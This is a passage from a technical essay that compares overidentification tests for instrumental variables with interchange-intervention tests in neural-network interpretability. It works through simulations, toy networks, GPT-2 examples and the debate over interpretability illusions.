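A large sample therefore doesn't guarantee strong instruments. Staiger and Stock reanalyzed Angrist and Krueger's data on schooling and quarter of birth, including 486,926 men born in the 1940s. With three quarter-of-birth instruments, F was 26 and the overidentification test rejected the model (p = 0.009). Combining quarter of birth with year and state of birth gave 178 instruments. F fell to 1.9, the p-value rose to 0.11, and the test no longer rejected the model. The second analysis also adjusted for age and state of birth, which may have removed a real flaw. Low power could also explain the result, and Staiger and Stock warn that the version of the test they used can have low power against small violations.

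### How often the Sargan test misses an invalid instrument

Kiviet and Kripfganz (2021), in *Instrument approval by the Sargan test and its consequences for coefficient estimation*, measured how often the test misses invalid instruments under fairly ordinary conditions. They simulated data with one cause, two instruments and 250 observations, and repeated each simulation 100,001 times. They varied three things:

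- Confounding: the correlation between the cause and the error term was 0.2 or 0.4.
- Strength: the first instrument's correlation with the cause was 0.3 or 0.6, and the second's was 0.1 or 0.4.
- Invalidity: the first instrument's correlation with the error term was 0 or 0.1, and the second's was 0 or 0.2.

They chose these values to avoid extremely weak or extremely invalid instruments. The table gives the results for a test with a nominal size of 5%.

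| First instrument's correlation with the error | Second instrument's correlation with the error | How often the Sargan test rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | very close to 5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 30% at most, and barely above 5% when the valid instrument was relatively weak |
| 0 | 0.2 | less than about 60% when the valid instrument was relatively weak and the invalid one relatively strong |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | quite often in some cases, but barely above 5% in two |

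In the second row, the test missed the invalid instrument at least 70% of the time. The estimated effect was too high in more than three quarters of the samples, when about half would be expected with a valid instrument.

The two cases in the last row had a different cause. Both instruments were invalid, and their ratios of invalidity to strength were similar (0.33 and 0.5), so their estimates were wrong by similar amounts. When Kiviet and Kripfganz increased the sample to 2,500, the test's power was often close to 100%, but not when these ratios were nearly equal. The mixtures of schooling that Tsao and colleagues describe would also go undetected in a larger sample.

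Kiviet and Kripfganz recommend a much stricter standard for passing. Researchers use the test to approve their instruments, so they should worry more about approving bad ones than about rejecting good ones. They might trust a model only if its p-value is above 50%, instead of the usual 5%. In the third row of the table, this rule would have detected the invalid instrument at least 90% of the time. It would also reject the scholarship and the letter, whose Q of 1.0 has a p-value of about 32%. Its major drawback is that half of all true models would fail too.

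### Weak instruments that make true models fail

Weak instruments can also cause too many rejections, because they bias two-stage least squares toward the simple comparison that ignores confounding. The estimate then includes some of the confounders' effect, which makes the residuals too small. By Staiger and Stock's formulas, if the error terms of the two equations have a correlation of 0.95 and the estimate is as biased as the simple comparison, the estimated residual variance is 1 − 0.95² times its true value, or just under a tenth of it. The Sargan statistic divides by this variance, so it can be far too large even if every instrument is valid.

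In one of their calculations, with 100 instruments, an average F of about 2 and a correlation of 0.99, a test with a nominal size of 5% rejected 97% of true models. A version of the test based on another estimator, limited information maximum likelihood (LIML), never rejected more than 5.2% in any setting they tried. LIML chooses b to minimize the share of the residual variance that the instruments predict, so a poor choice of b is less likely to cause a rejection.

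Lane and Windmeijer extended this comparison to errors with unequal variances. They compared Hansen's J, which uses two-stage least squares, with the Kleibergen-Paap test, a rank test that corresponds to using LIML. Their simulations had 120 observations and either two or four instruments. When confounding was low or moderate, the two tests performed similarly in most settings, and both often rejected fewer than 5% of true models. With two instruments and a correlation of 0.95 between the errors, J rejected up to about 25% of true models. When the variances were very unequal, it rejected about 9% even with instruments that economists would usually consider fairly strong. The Kleibergen-Paap test stayed much closer to 5%, though it rejected too rarely when the instruments were very weak.

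They then used both tests on a well-known problem in macroeconomics, estimating how much people change their spending over time when interest rates change. The data cover 11 countries, and the four instruments include earlier inflation and consumption growth. A researcher can treat the interest rate as the cause and consumption growth as the outcome, or the other way around. The two equations describe the same relationship, so instruments that are valid for one are valid for the other. But the instruments predict interest rates much better than consumption growth.

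This version of the F statistic allows for unequal variances, and the critical value for both tests is 7.81.

| Country | F, interest rate as cause | F, consumption growth as cause | J, interest rate as cause | J, consumption growth as cause | Kleibergen-Paap, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 19.2 | 2.5 | 8.78 | 9.49 | 8.89 |
| France | 42.0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 2.07 | 0.45 |
| Netherlands | 12.2 | 1.7 | 3.69 | 9.91 | 3.69 |
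| Sweden | 21.2 | 0.9 | 2.59 | 13.28 | 2.59 |
| United States | 8.1 | 2.7 | 7.14 | 9.84 | 7.58 |

J rejected the model only for Australia when the interest rate was the cause, but for six of the 11 countries when consumption growth was the cause. The Kleibergen-Paap statistic was the same both ways, because the rank of a matrix doesn't depend on which column the researcher calls the outcome. It rejected the model only for Australia, and there would be a 43% chance of at least one such rejection even if all 11 models were true.

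Lane and Windmeijer conclude that J rejects too often here, and that invalid instruments probably don't explain why published estimates vary so much. The first conclusion is convincing, since reversing an equation can't make its instruments invalid. The second is less certain because in seven of the countries, the instruments did not meet a strict standard of strength even with the interest rate as the cause, so the Kleibergen-Paap test may have missed some invalid instruments.

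Changing the test does not fully solve the problem. Davidson and MacKinnon show that none of the overidentification tests they study is robust to weak instruments. They recommend the bootstrap, in which the researcher simulates many data sets from the fitted model and checks whether the observed statistic is unusually large compared with the simulated ones. This works well only if the instruments are not too weak. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021) argues for a higher standard of instrument strength, because two-stage least squares can mislead even when the sample is large and the instruments are strong by economists' usual standards.

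### A false label with an accuracy of 81.25%

A swap in a neural network can also be weak, even though there is almost no noise. A weak intervention barely changes its target variable, or changes it in cases where the rival hypotheses predict the same output.

In the logic puzzle that Li and colleagues gave to GPT-2 small, the answer is "(o1 and o2) or o3", and o4 stands for (o1 and o2). Suppose a site holds only o3, but a researcher claims that it holds the full answer. A swap should then make the network give the source's answer. In fact, the swap brings in only o3, which the later layers combine with the base's o4:

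- Predicted output: (o4 of the source) or (o3 of the source)
- Actual output: (o4 of the base) or (o3 of the source)

If o3 is true in the source, both are true. If it is false, they differ only when o4 has different values in the base and the source. With o1, o2 and o3 each true half the time, independently, the calculation is:

1. The source's o3 is false with probability 1/2.
2. In any one puzzle, o4 is true with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
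3. The base and source have different values of o4 with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.
4. The prediction is wrong with probability 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, or 18.75%.

The error shows up in 12 of the 64 pairs of rows, so the false label has an IIA of 81.25%. Li and colleagues found a site of this kind in the trained network, with a measured IIA of about 78%.

The score is high partly because o3 equals the answer in seven of the eight rows, all except the one where o4 is true and o3 is false. The score also depends on the mix of puzzles. If o1 and o2 were each true only 20% of the time, o4 would be true 4% of the time, and the same false label would have an IIA of about 96%.

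Testing more random pairs would make the estimate of 81.25% more precise but would not lower it, whereas a larger sample would eventually have exposed the bad scholarship. A researcher who required every prediction to hold would have an 87% chance of rejecting the label after ten random pairs. But researchers who accept scores below 100% need to know whether the failures are random or concentrated where the claim is wrong.

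Recent papers describe a high IIA in different ways. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) states that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes it more cautiously, as a sign that interventions on the learned subspaces change the output consistently with interventions on the high-level variables. The cautious description fits the o3 site, where the output is consistent with the label for 52 of the 64 pairs (81%). The first description would be false there, unless "high" means well above 81%.

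### Swaps that should change the output

Geiger and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2021. In their study of whether one sentence follows from another, they called a pair of inputs "impactful" if the swap changes the high-level model's output. They singled out these pairs to isolate the causal effect of the swap. On all other pairs the output should stay the same, so a site the network doesn't use passes the test.

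When they mapped success rates across BERT's layers and token positions, they counted only swaps that changed the output. They also looked for the largest set of examples, out of 1,000, in which every swap between two members worked in both directions, and they required the set to include at least one impactful pair. This requirement excludes sets in which no swap should change the output, but it's weak because one impactful pair is enough for a set of hundreds of examples.

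For the claim that a site holds the full answer to the logic puzzle, 30 of the 64 pairs are impactful. The table compares three things that the site might really hold:

| What the site really holds | IIA, all 64 pairs | 30 impactful pairs | 34 other pairs | 12 pairs that separate the answer from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only o3 | 81% | 70% | 91% | 0% |
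| Nothing that the network uses | 53% | 0% | 100% | 25% |

The impactful pairs easily expose an unused site. They are less effective against a site that holds only o3. Its score falls only from 81% to 70%, because 21 of the pairs have the same predicted output whether the site holds the answer or only o3. For example, if all three facts are false in the base and the source differs only in o3, both claims predict that the answer will change from false to true. This swap has a large effect but provides no evidence about which claim is right.

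Using only impactful pairs also discards useful evidence. Three of the 12 separating pairs are not impactful. In these, the base's answer is true because of o3, and the source's answer is true because of o4. The output should stay true if the site holds the full answer, but become false if it holds only o3.

### A first-stage check for interchange interventions

Researchers could report the strength of their swaps along with IIA, as economists report F along with the overidentification test. Three numbers would cover most of what a reader needs:

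- how often the swap changes the high-level variable
- how often it changes the predicted output
- how many pairs separate the claim from each named rival, and the accuracy on those pairs alone

Everything except the accuracy comes from running the high-level models, which costs almost nothing. A researcher can therefore calculate these counts before running the network, and choose different pairs if there are too few useful ones. For the logic puzzle, with all 64 pairs, they are:

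| Claim about the site | Rival | Variable changes | Predicted output changes | Separating pairs | IIA of the claim if the rival is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It holds o4 | It holds p | 24 | 12 | 20 | 69% |
| It holds p | It holds o4 | 24 | 16 | 20 | 69% |
| It holds the full answer | It holds only o3 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 81% |
| It holds o4 | It holds o1 and o2 separately | 24 | 12 | 0 | 100% |

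The swaps for the full answer look the strongest in the first two columns, but they include fewer separating pairs than the swaps for o4 and p. A first-stage check that used only those columns would therefore be misleading. A researcher can measure an instrument's strength as a single quantity without naming an alternative to the model, but a swap can be strong against one alternative and useless against another.

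Accuracy on separating pairs is easy to interpret when the output is true or false, because the result on each pair contradicts either the claim or the rival. Accuracy should be close to 100% if the claim is right and close to 0% if the rival is right. A value near 50% suggests neither describes the site well. With more possible outputs, both predictions can be wrong, so the researcher should report the accuracy of each.

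The same counts are useful for the pairs used to fit the alignment map. A site that has no effect on the network's output satisfies 52 of the 64 constraints for o4, so training on random pairs may only weakly penalize choosing such a site. If the search selects one, the claim will fail on the swaps that should change the answer, even if the network represents o4 at another site. Weak swaps in training can therefore cause a true claim to be rejected, much as weak instruments can by producing a poor estimate of b.

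None of this establishes that the swap moves the variable. Economists observe years of schooling directly, but the first two numbers for a network describe what would happen if the claim were true, so they are the same even for a site that the network ignores. Comparing them with how often the network's output actually changes partly addresses this problem. At the site that holds only o3, the output changes for 24 pairs instead of the predicted 30, and at an unused site it never changes. But two hypotheses can predict the same number of changes for different pairs, so matching totals would not confirm the claim.

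A strong first stage is also no evidence that the exclusion restriction holds. In the wage example, the scholarship has by far the larger F, but it is the invalid instrument. Similarly, finding that a swap reliably changes the output doesn't show that it does so through the named variable. A statistically significant F doesn't guarantee that the instruments are strong enough, either. Staiger and Stock calculate that with ten instruments and an average F of about 4, a test would detect the instruments' effect on the cause more than 99% of the time, but two-stage least squares would still have a quarter of the bias of the simple comparison.

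A flexible alignment map can also produce high accuracy on separating pairs. The researcher should therefore fit a map for the rival high-level model with the same method and amount of data, and test both maps on separating pairs that neither has seen. If both maps score near 100%, the researcher cannot tell from this test which high-level model describes the network, even though the pairs separate the two models.

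Finally, the check covers only the rivals the researcher names, and some of them, like the one in the last row of the table, have no separating pairs.

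## False models that satisfy every tested constraint

The argument from many constraints also assumes that a false model violates at least one constraint that the researcher tests. Even with strong instruments and strong swaps, a false model can satisfy every tested constraint, and more data of the same kind then only makes it look better supported.

### Instruments that share an error

Suppose again that a year of schooling itself raises pay by $2 an hour. The scholarship adds 2 years of schooling, and living near a college adds 1 year. This time, both instruments lead people to study in a city, and each year of study there gives them contacts that later raise their pay by another $1 an hour.

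| | Scholarship | Nearby college |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on schooling | 2 | 1 |
| Effect on wages through schooling | 4 | 2 |
| Effect on wages through city contacts | 2 | 1 |
| Total effect on wages | 6 | 3 |
| Ratio | 3 | 3 |

The estimate is $3 and Q is zero, so the test rejects this model no more often than a true one, however large the sample is.

The test can detect only differences between the instruments' errors, and here both ratios are too high by 1. Equal errors are much less surprising when a side effect accompanies the cause itself, as city life does here, than when the two direct effects have unrelated causes. Ten scholarships of the same kind would give nine surplus constraints, all of which would hold.

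An instrument with a different error would expose the problem. Suppose an offer of free correspondence courses, studied at home, adds 1 year of schooling and raises wages by $2 an hour. If the standard errors for the effects on wages are 0.1, Q rises from 0 to 83, above the critical value of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. But the correspondence courses contribute 69 of the 83, so the only valid instrument looks like the invalid one, and dropping it would return Q to 0 while leaving the wrong estimate.

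Parente and Santos Silva state their warning in terms of moment conditions, which here require each instrument to be uncorrelated with the error term at the true causal effect. In the example, the true effect of $2 leaves 6 − 2 × 2 = $2 of the scholarship's effect and 3 − 2 × 1 = $1 of the college's effect unexplained, so both conditions are false. An effect of $3 would leave nothing unexplained for either instrument, so the model still passes the test.

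A pass means more if the researcher has separate evidence that one of the instruments is valid. If we knew that the scholarship was valid, its error would be zero, so agreement would be evidence that the college's error is zero too.

### Causes made of several parts

Two instruments can also give the same misleading answer even when neither has a side effect, as in the earlier example where a year of academic schooling adds $3 to the hourly wage and a year of vocational schooling adds $1.

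In the general version that Tsao and colleagues study, the researcher observes a total A = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ but not its parts. An instrument changes part j by δⱼ, and each unit of part j changes the outcome by βⱼ. The estimate from that instrument then approaches

(β₁δ₁ + … + βₖδₖ) / (α₁δ₁ + … + αₖδₖ)

For years of schooling, every α is 1. An instrument that adds half a year of each kind gives (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) / 1 = $2.

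Tsao and colleagues argue that the true effect of one more year is undefined until somebody specifies what the year would consist of. They formalize this specification as a probability distribution over the parts for each value of the total. The distribution has to set the parts independently of their usual causes and make them add up to the stated total, and the effect of one more unit must not depend on the starting point. If one more unit of the total changes part j by dⱼ on average, the effect is β₁d₁ + … + βₖdₖ. For example, replacing one vocational year with two academic years raises the total by one and adds 2 × 3 − 1 = $5.

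The estimate is right for every such policy only under proportional aggregation, which means that each part's effect is proportional to its weight in the total (βⱼ = ταⱼ for some number τ). For example, an extra year of kindergarten would have to raise wages as much as an extra year of high school. Otherwise, the estimate is generally right only if the policy changes the parts in the same proportions as the instrument did, a condition Tsao and colleagues consider highly contrived. That seems too harsh if the policy offers more scholarships of the same kind, but the estimate would still be a poor guide to other ways of adding schooling.

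Aggregation also looks exactly like a violation of the exclusion restriction. Suppose an instrument adds only academic schooling. Among people with the same total years and the same confounders, those who received the instrument have more academic years and earn more, so the instrument seems to affect wages directly. Tsao and colleagues prove that, with linear effects and normally distributed errors, the data have the same distribution as data from a model with a single cause and a direct effect of

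Σβⱼδⱼ − (Σαⱼβⱼ)(Σαⱼδⱼ) / Σαⱼ²

If the instrument adds one academic year, the apparent direct effect is 3 − (4 × 1) / 2 = $1. The instrument then adds 1 year of schooling and $3 an hour, as the nearby college did when it came with better-paid jobs. No amount of data on the instrument, total schooling, wages and even the confounder could distinguish the two explanations. If the instrument adds equal amounts of both kinds of schooling, the apparent direct effect is zero, even though the two kinds affect wages differently.

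Tsao and colleagues then asked whether the Sargan test can detect when the parts of a cause have unequal effects. They simulated a cause with two parts and two instruments. They fixed the second part's effect at 2 and varied the first part's effect from −1 to 4 in steps of 0.1. For each value and each of three combinations of instrument strength, they generated 100 data sets of 1,000 observations and ran the test at the 1% and 50% levels.

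| Instruments | Correlations with the total | Share of each instrument's effect that goes to the first part | Power of the Sargan test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.79 and 0.59 | 62.5% and 66.7% | rises as the parts' effects move apart, as expected |
| One strong, one weak | 0.98 and 0.04 | 62.5% and 33.3% | very low at the 1% level, somewhat better at 50% |
| Both weak | 0.14 and 0.07 | 60.0% and 61.5% | practically none at either level |

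They recommend using the test with strong instruments and a lenient threshold. The usual check for strength, a first-stage F of at least 10, might not have caught the weak instruments, because most of the data sets with two weak instruments passed it.

The weakness of the instruments probably explains only part of the result in the last row. The two estimates differ by the difference between the shares multiplied by the difference between the parts' effects. The second difference is at most 3 in the simulation, so the estimates from the two weak instruments differ by at most 0.05, compared with 0.88 when one instrument is strong and the other weak. The two weak instruments change the parts in almost the same proportions, so their estimates would nearly agree even if the instruments were much stronger.

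If the proportions are identical across instruments, the null hypothesis of the Sargan test is true even though proportional aggregation fails. With three or more parts, the null hypothesis can be true even when the proportions differ. Suppose three kinds of schooling add $3, $2 and $1. If one instrument increases only the $2 kind and another increases the other two by equal amounts, both estimates are $2.

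A variable in a high-level model similarly summarizes many numbers in the network's hidden state. If all the sources come from one kind of text, they may change those numbers in similar proportions, and the swaps will then support an interpretation that fails for other sources. Unlike the economist, the researcher can examine the parts of the summary. Geiger and colleagues split their subspace for entailment and found that its parts represented the identities of two words.

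### A swap that works through an inactive path

A swap can also produce the right output through a path that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and illustrates it with a network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 both hold the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect.

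| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Base, input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after swapping the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose a researcher claims that the halfway direction carries the input to the output. The source and the base differ by 4 along unit 1, so the swap adds 2 to unit 1 and 2 to unit 2. Unit 2 is now active, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the claim predicts. The prediction also holds for every other base and source, so the IIA is 100%. But in an ordinary run, the input reaches the output only through unit 3.

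The direction combines a unit that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output with a unit that affects the output but never varies. Neither unit could pass the test alone. In instrumental-variable terms, the swap violates exclusion because it affects the output through unit 2 instead of the path being tested. The false claim about gender and verbs passed its test in a similar way.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model relies partly on which of the two names came first. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from the feed-forward part of layer 8. That part has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the hidden state that seemed to carry the order of the names.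 They measured how far a swap moved the model's preference from the right name toward the wrong one, where 0% is no movement and 100% makes the two names equally likely on average.

| What the swap replaces in the feed-forward hidden state | Movement toward the other name | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
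| Only the part that has no effect on later layers | 0% | 0.0% |

A single direction moved the output much more than all 3,072 units together. For comparison, a direction in the main hidden state after layer 8 moved the output by 140.7%, and still moved it by 127.5% under the same kind of check.

Makelov and colleagues also consider the possibility that the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the order of the names but normally cancel each other out, and that the swap changes only one of them. They find this implausible, because their results suggest that almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a network would need such a pair.

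### Replies and later work

Several of the researchers behind DAS objected to the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the toy network has two equally good descriptions. If we rotate the first two units by 45 degrees, one new coordinate contributes x to the output and the other contributes −x. Together with unit 3, the network computes

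x − x + x

Replacing either positive x with the source's value gives the source's output. There is no mathematical reason to treat the original units as the right coordinates, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but they reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix numbers from different components.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the check for illusions, which repeats the swap after removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. They apply it to unit 3, which both sides consider genuine. By their calculation, only 20% of the effect remains, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 would be classified as an illusion. But a swap along a direction requires a vector of length one, and their calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but the halfway direction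 also passes. Without rescaling, the halfway direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than unit 3 does. Either way, the check cannot identify the illusory direction in this toy network, though it may still work in GPT-2, where later layers read many directions.

Their other main objection is that an IIA of 4.2% is a failed alignment in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this. They argue that several components may share a signal, so one that moves the preference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer. That is a fair defense of their measure, but a claim with an IIA of 4.2% would fail any reasonable accuracy test. The GPT-2 result therefore shows how a misleading effect arises, while the toy network shows how a false claim passes such a test.

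In November 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?* proposed comparing each learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same site. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w list how much the output changes per unit of each coordinate. For small changes, swapping a direction d has the effect

(d · w)(d · Δ)

The effects of swapping each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together move the output the opposite way. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the first coordinate varies but only the second affects the output, so swapping the whole state has no effect. Swapping the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1/2, and swapping the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −1/2.

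In the paper's experiments, swapping along the direction that DAS learned with its usual loss function had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at most sites inside the networks. It also changed the output at some sites where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Training the direction to match the whole-state effect, rather than to produce the source's answer as strongly as possible, removed most of the excess. This is good evidence that the usual training objective favors directions with excess effects. IIA can fail to detect the excess because it measures only whether the answer changed, not by how much.

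The comparison depends on the choice of site. In the toy network, swapping all three units gives an output of 5, the same as the halfway direction, so the comparison shows no discrepancy. If the site contains only units 1 and 2, swapping both leaves the output at 1, and the discrepancy is obvious. The paper also leaves open whether an effect beyond that of the whole-state swap is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues would say, reveals structure that the network has but doesn't ordinarily use.

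### Many perfect interpretations of one small network

The toy network has two descriptions that pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts how many such descriptions a trained network can have. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Exclusive or can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

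Méloux and his coauthors first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with their inputs, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate variables. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

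Other networks gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. (Each median excludes networks with none.) Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

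The 159 alignments are the most relevant count here, since the 45,543 interpretations didn't have to pass any swaps. The swap test is also unusually easy, because "exclusive or" has only four inputs apart from some random noise, which gives 16 pairs of base and source for each variable. The number of interpretations fell when the researchers trained a network on up to four logic gates at once, which suggests that richer tasks can rule some out, though a modest reduction would still leave many.

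### Two inputs that are always equal

A small set of inputs can hide even a plain mistake about causes. For example, a network might take two inputs, with only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) available for testing. The network copies the first input to a hidden unit and then to the output, and it ignores the second. A researcher proposes a high-level model in which the second input sets the hidden unit. Swapping the hidden unit's value between the two pairs always gives the output this model predicts, but on (1, 0) the network would output 1 and the model would predict 0.

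The same thing could happen in the logic puzzle. If o1 and o2 were equal in every puzzle, a network could compute "o1 or o3" and always be right. Only four rows of the table would occur, giving 16 pairs of base and source. The and-first model, with its variable o4 = (o1 and o2), would make the correct prediction for all 16. A single puzzle in which only o1 is true would reveal the error, because the network would output "true" instead of "false".

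Adding the condition that the inputs are equal makes the claim's predictions correct, but the claim still names the wrong input as the cause. Some accurate claims do need such conditions, because networks often use shortcuts that work only on typical inputs, and an accurate description of a shortcut has to include that restriction. No finite set of inputs can exclude every failure of this type, since a network could always behave differently on the next input.

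### Unseparated, untested and canceling

These examples belong to three different situations, and more testing helps in only two of them.

| Situation | Examples | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| No possible intervention separates the model from the truth | Describing the toy network as x or as x − x + x | Nothing |
| Only untested interventions would separate them | A network that ignores o2 when o1 and o2 are always equal | A puzzle in which o1 and o2 differ |
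| | A site that holds o1 and o2 separately, described as holding o4 | A swap of o1 alone |
| Errors cancel in the tested comparisons | Two instruments that are both wrong by $1 | An instrument with a different error |
| | Two subspaces with opposite effects, in a layer described as irrelevant | A swap of one subspace while the other stays fixed |

For the site that holds o1 and o2 separately, a suitable base has only o2 true and a suitable source has only o1 true, so o4 is false in both. Swapping in the source's o1 alone makes both facts true at the site, so the network should answer "true". If the site held only a finished value of o4, it would have no separate o1 to swap.

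Untested and canceling errors overlap, since a further intervention would expose either, but canceling errors have already affected the tests. Both instruments were wrong, and each swap of the whole layer changed both subspaces, but the comparison came out as predicted. Repeating it with new sources wouldn't help unless they stopped the errors from canceling. The researcher has to change one of the canceling parts separately.

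People can easily mistake an untested difference for one that no intervention can detect. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) study steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden state, for example to make it more polite. They prove that if later layers ignore a direction, adding it to the steering vector does not change the outputs, provided the changes are small. Infinitely many vectors therefore produce the same outputs, so output tests cannot identify which one represents politeness.

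In the toy network, adding 1 to unit 2 raises the output by 2, and so does adding 1 to both unit 1 and unit 2. But swapping unit 2 changes nothing, because unit 2 is 0 in both runs, while swapping the combined direction produces the source run's output. The two directions are equivalent only for the kind of intervention that Venkatesh and Kurapath consider.

The interventions in Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments may also have been too weak. They added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors in two language models and found average differences of about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations in the measured traits, which they treat as negligible. In one case, two vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) also had nearly the same effect. This could mean that many directions have the same effect, or that neither vector had much effect.

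### Whether an undetectable error is an error

If no possible intervention separates a model from the truth, should we call it false?

One answer is no, because the two models make the same predictions about anything anyone could do to the network. Either works equally well for predicting or controlling it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Wu and colleagues similarly hold that causal abstraction can establish only that a given set of interventions doesn't distinguish two systems, not that the systems have the same structure. They expect complex networks to have several fully correct abstractions.

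The other answer is that a causal abstraction claim is about what happens inside the network, and its predictions are only evidence for it. If one explanation has the network compute "a or b" first and another has it compute "a and not b" first, somebody who wants to understand the network needs to know which is right. On this view, the tests are too permissive. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including a causal reason for leaving any of them out. Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation, but simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the paper's experiments.

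The first answer seems better for truly undetectable differences. If two explanations agree after every possible intervention, it is hard to say what they still disagree about. The descriptions x and x − x + x, for example, differ only in the coordinates they use for the same three units. But this defense doesn't cover explanations that merely have the same IIA. A study that swaps one site at a time, using states from ordinary inputs, tries only a small fraction of the possible interventions, and most explanations that its results don't distinguish probably make different predictions about the rest.

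## What a failed constraint shows

A high-level model can pass every test and still be false. Each prediction depends on the model, the alignment map, the swap and the choice of inputs, and a fault in any of them can produce the wrong output. A sound model can therefore fail some tests, which complicates the last premise of the argument from many constraints, that a failed swap counts against the interpretation.

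| Where the fault lies | Example | What would remove the failure |
|---|---|---|
| High-level model | A site in the logic puzzle network holds o4, but the researcher claims that it holds p | A different high-level model |
| Alignment map | The network does compute the full answer, but the researcher looks for it at a site that holds only o3 | A different site or subspace |
| Swap | The swap switches on a unit that stays off for every ordinary input | A swap that leaves the network in an ordinary state |
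| Input set | A language model finds a name by its position in a list, but only near the ends of the list | A claim about fewer inputs |

Only the explanation in the first row is a reason to give up the high-level model. The other three are sometimes correct and sometimes excuses for keeping the model. Economists have the same difficulty when an overidentification test rejects.

### Valid instruments that disagree

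The overidentification test assumes that the cause has the same effect on everyone. In the first wage example, the scholarship added 2 years of schooling and $4 an hour, and the nearby college added 1 year and $3 an hour, partly because college towns have better-paid jobs. Suppose instead that college towns don't have better-paid jobs, but that a year of schooling adds $2 an hour for people who stay in school because of the scholarship and $3 an hour for people who stay because of the college. Both instruments are then valid and both ratios are correct. The four effects are the same as before, so with standard errors of 0.1, Q is again 80 and the test rejects.

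Each ratio is now a local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect among the people whose treatment the instrument changes. If the treatment is going to college and the instrument is a scholarship, people who would go without the scholarship and people who wouldn't go even with it don't affect the ratio. The ratio has this meaning only if an instrument that leads some people into the treatment leads no one out of it. Black, Joo and LaLonde (2020) state this condition, and they also consider it a drawback that the estimate applies only to a very specific group.

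A rejection can therefore mean that there is more than one LATE (Lee, 2015, *A Consistent Variance Estimator for 2SLS When Instruments Identify Different LATEs*). The usual standard errors for two-stage least squares are then wrong, because they assume that the constraints hold at the estimated value.

The clearest example is Tennessee's STAR project, which randomly assigned pupils to small or larger classes. In *When Is GMM Actually LATE?*, Chow and Kasahara (2026) treated the assignments in 80 schools as 80 instruments. The estimated effect of a small class on math scores ranged from −0.93 to +0.90 standard deviations across schools, and the J test rejected the hypothesis that the true effects were equal. Random assignment makes hidden confounders an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't guarantee exclusion, which Chow and Kasahara have to assume separately to attribute the rejection to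 unequal effects. Four standard ways of combining the instruments gave overall estimates of 0.224, 0.205, 0.172 and 0.176. These differ partly because the methods weight the schools differently, so when effects are unequal, the choice of method also determines whose effects the estimate describes.

Unequal effects don't automatically explain a failed constraint, though. Hahn, Kuersteiner and colleagues (2024), in *Overidentification in Shift-Share Designs*, studied instruments that predict how strongly a national change affects each local area. To measure exposure to Chinese imports, for example, a researcher multiplies each industry's share of the local economy by a national import shock to that industry, and adds up the results. One defense of this instrument is that the local shares are unrelated to other influences on the outcome. Each share would then be a valid instrument by itself,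 which gives many surplus constraints. Another defense relies on the national shocks and implies different constraints. In well-known data on Chinese imports and US local labor markets, Hahn and colleagues found evidence against both defenses.

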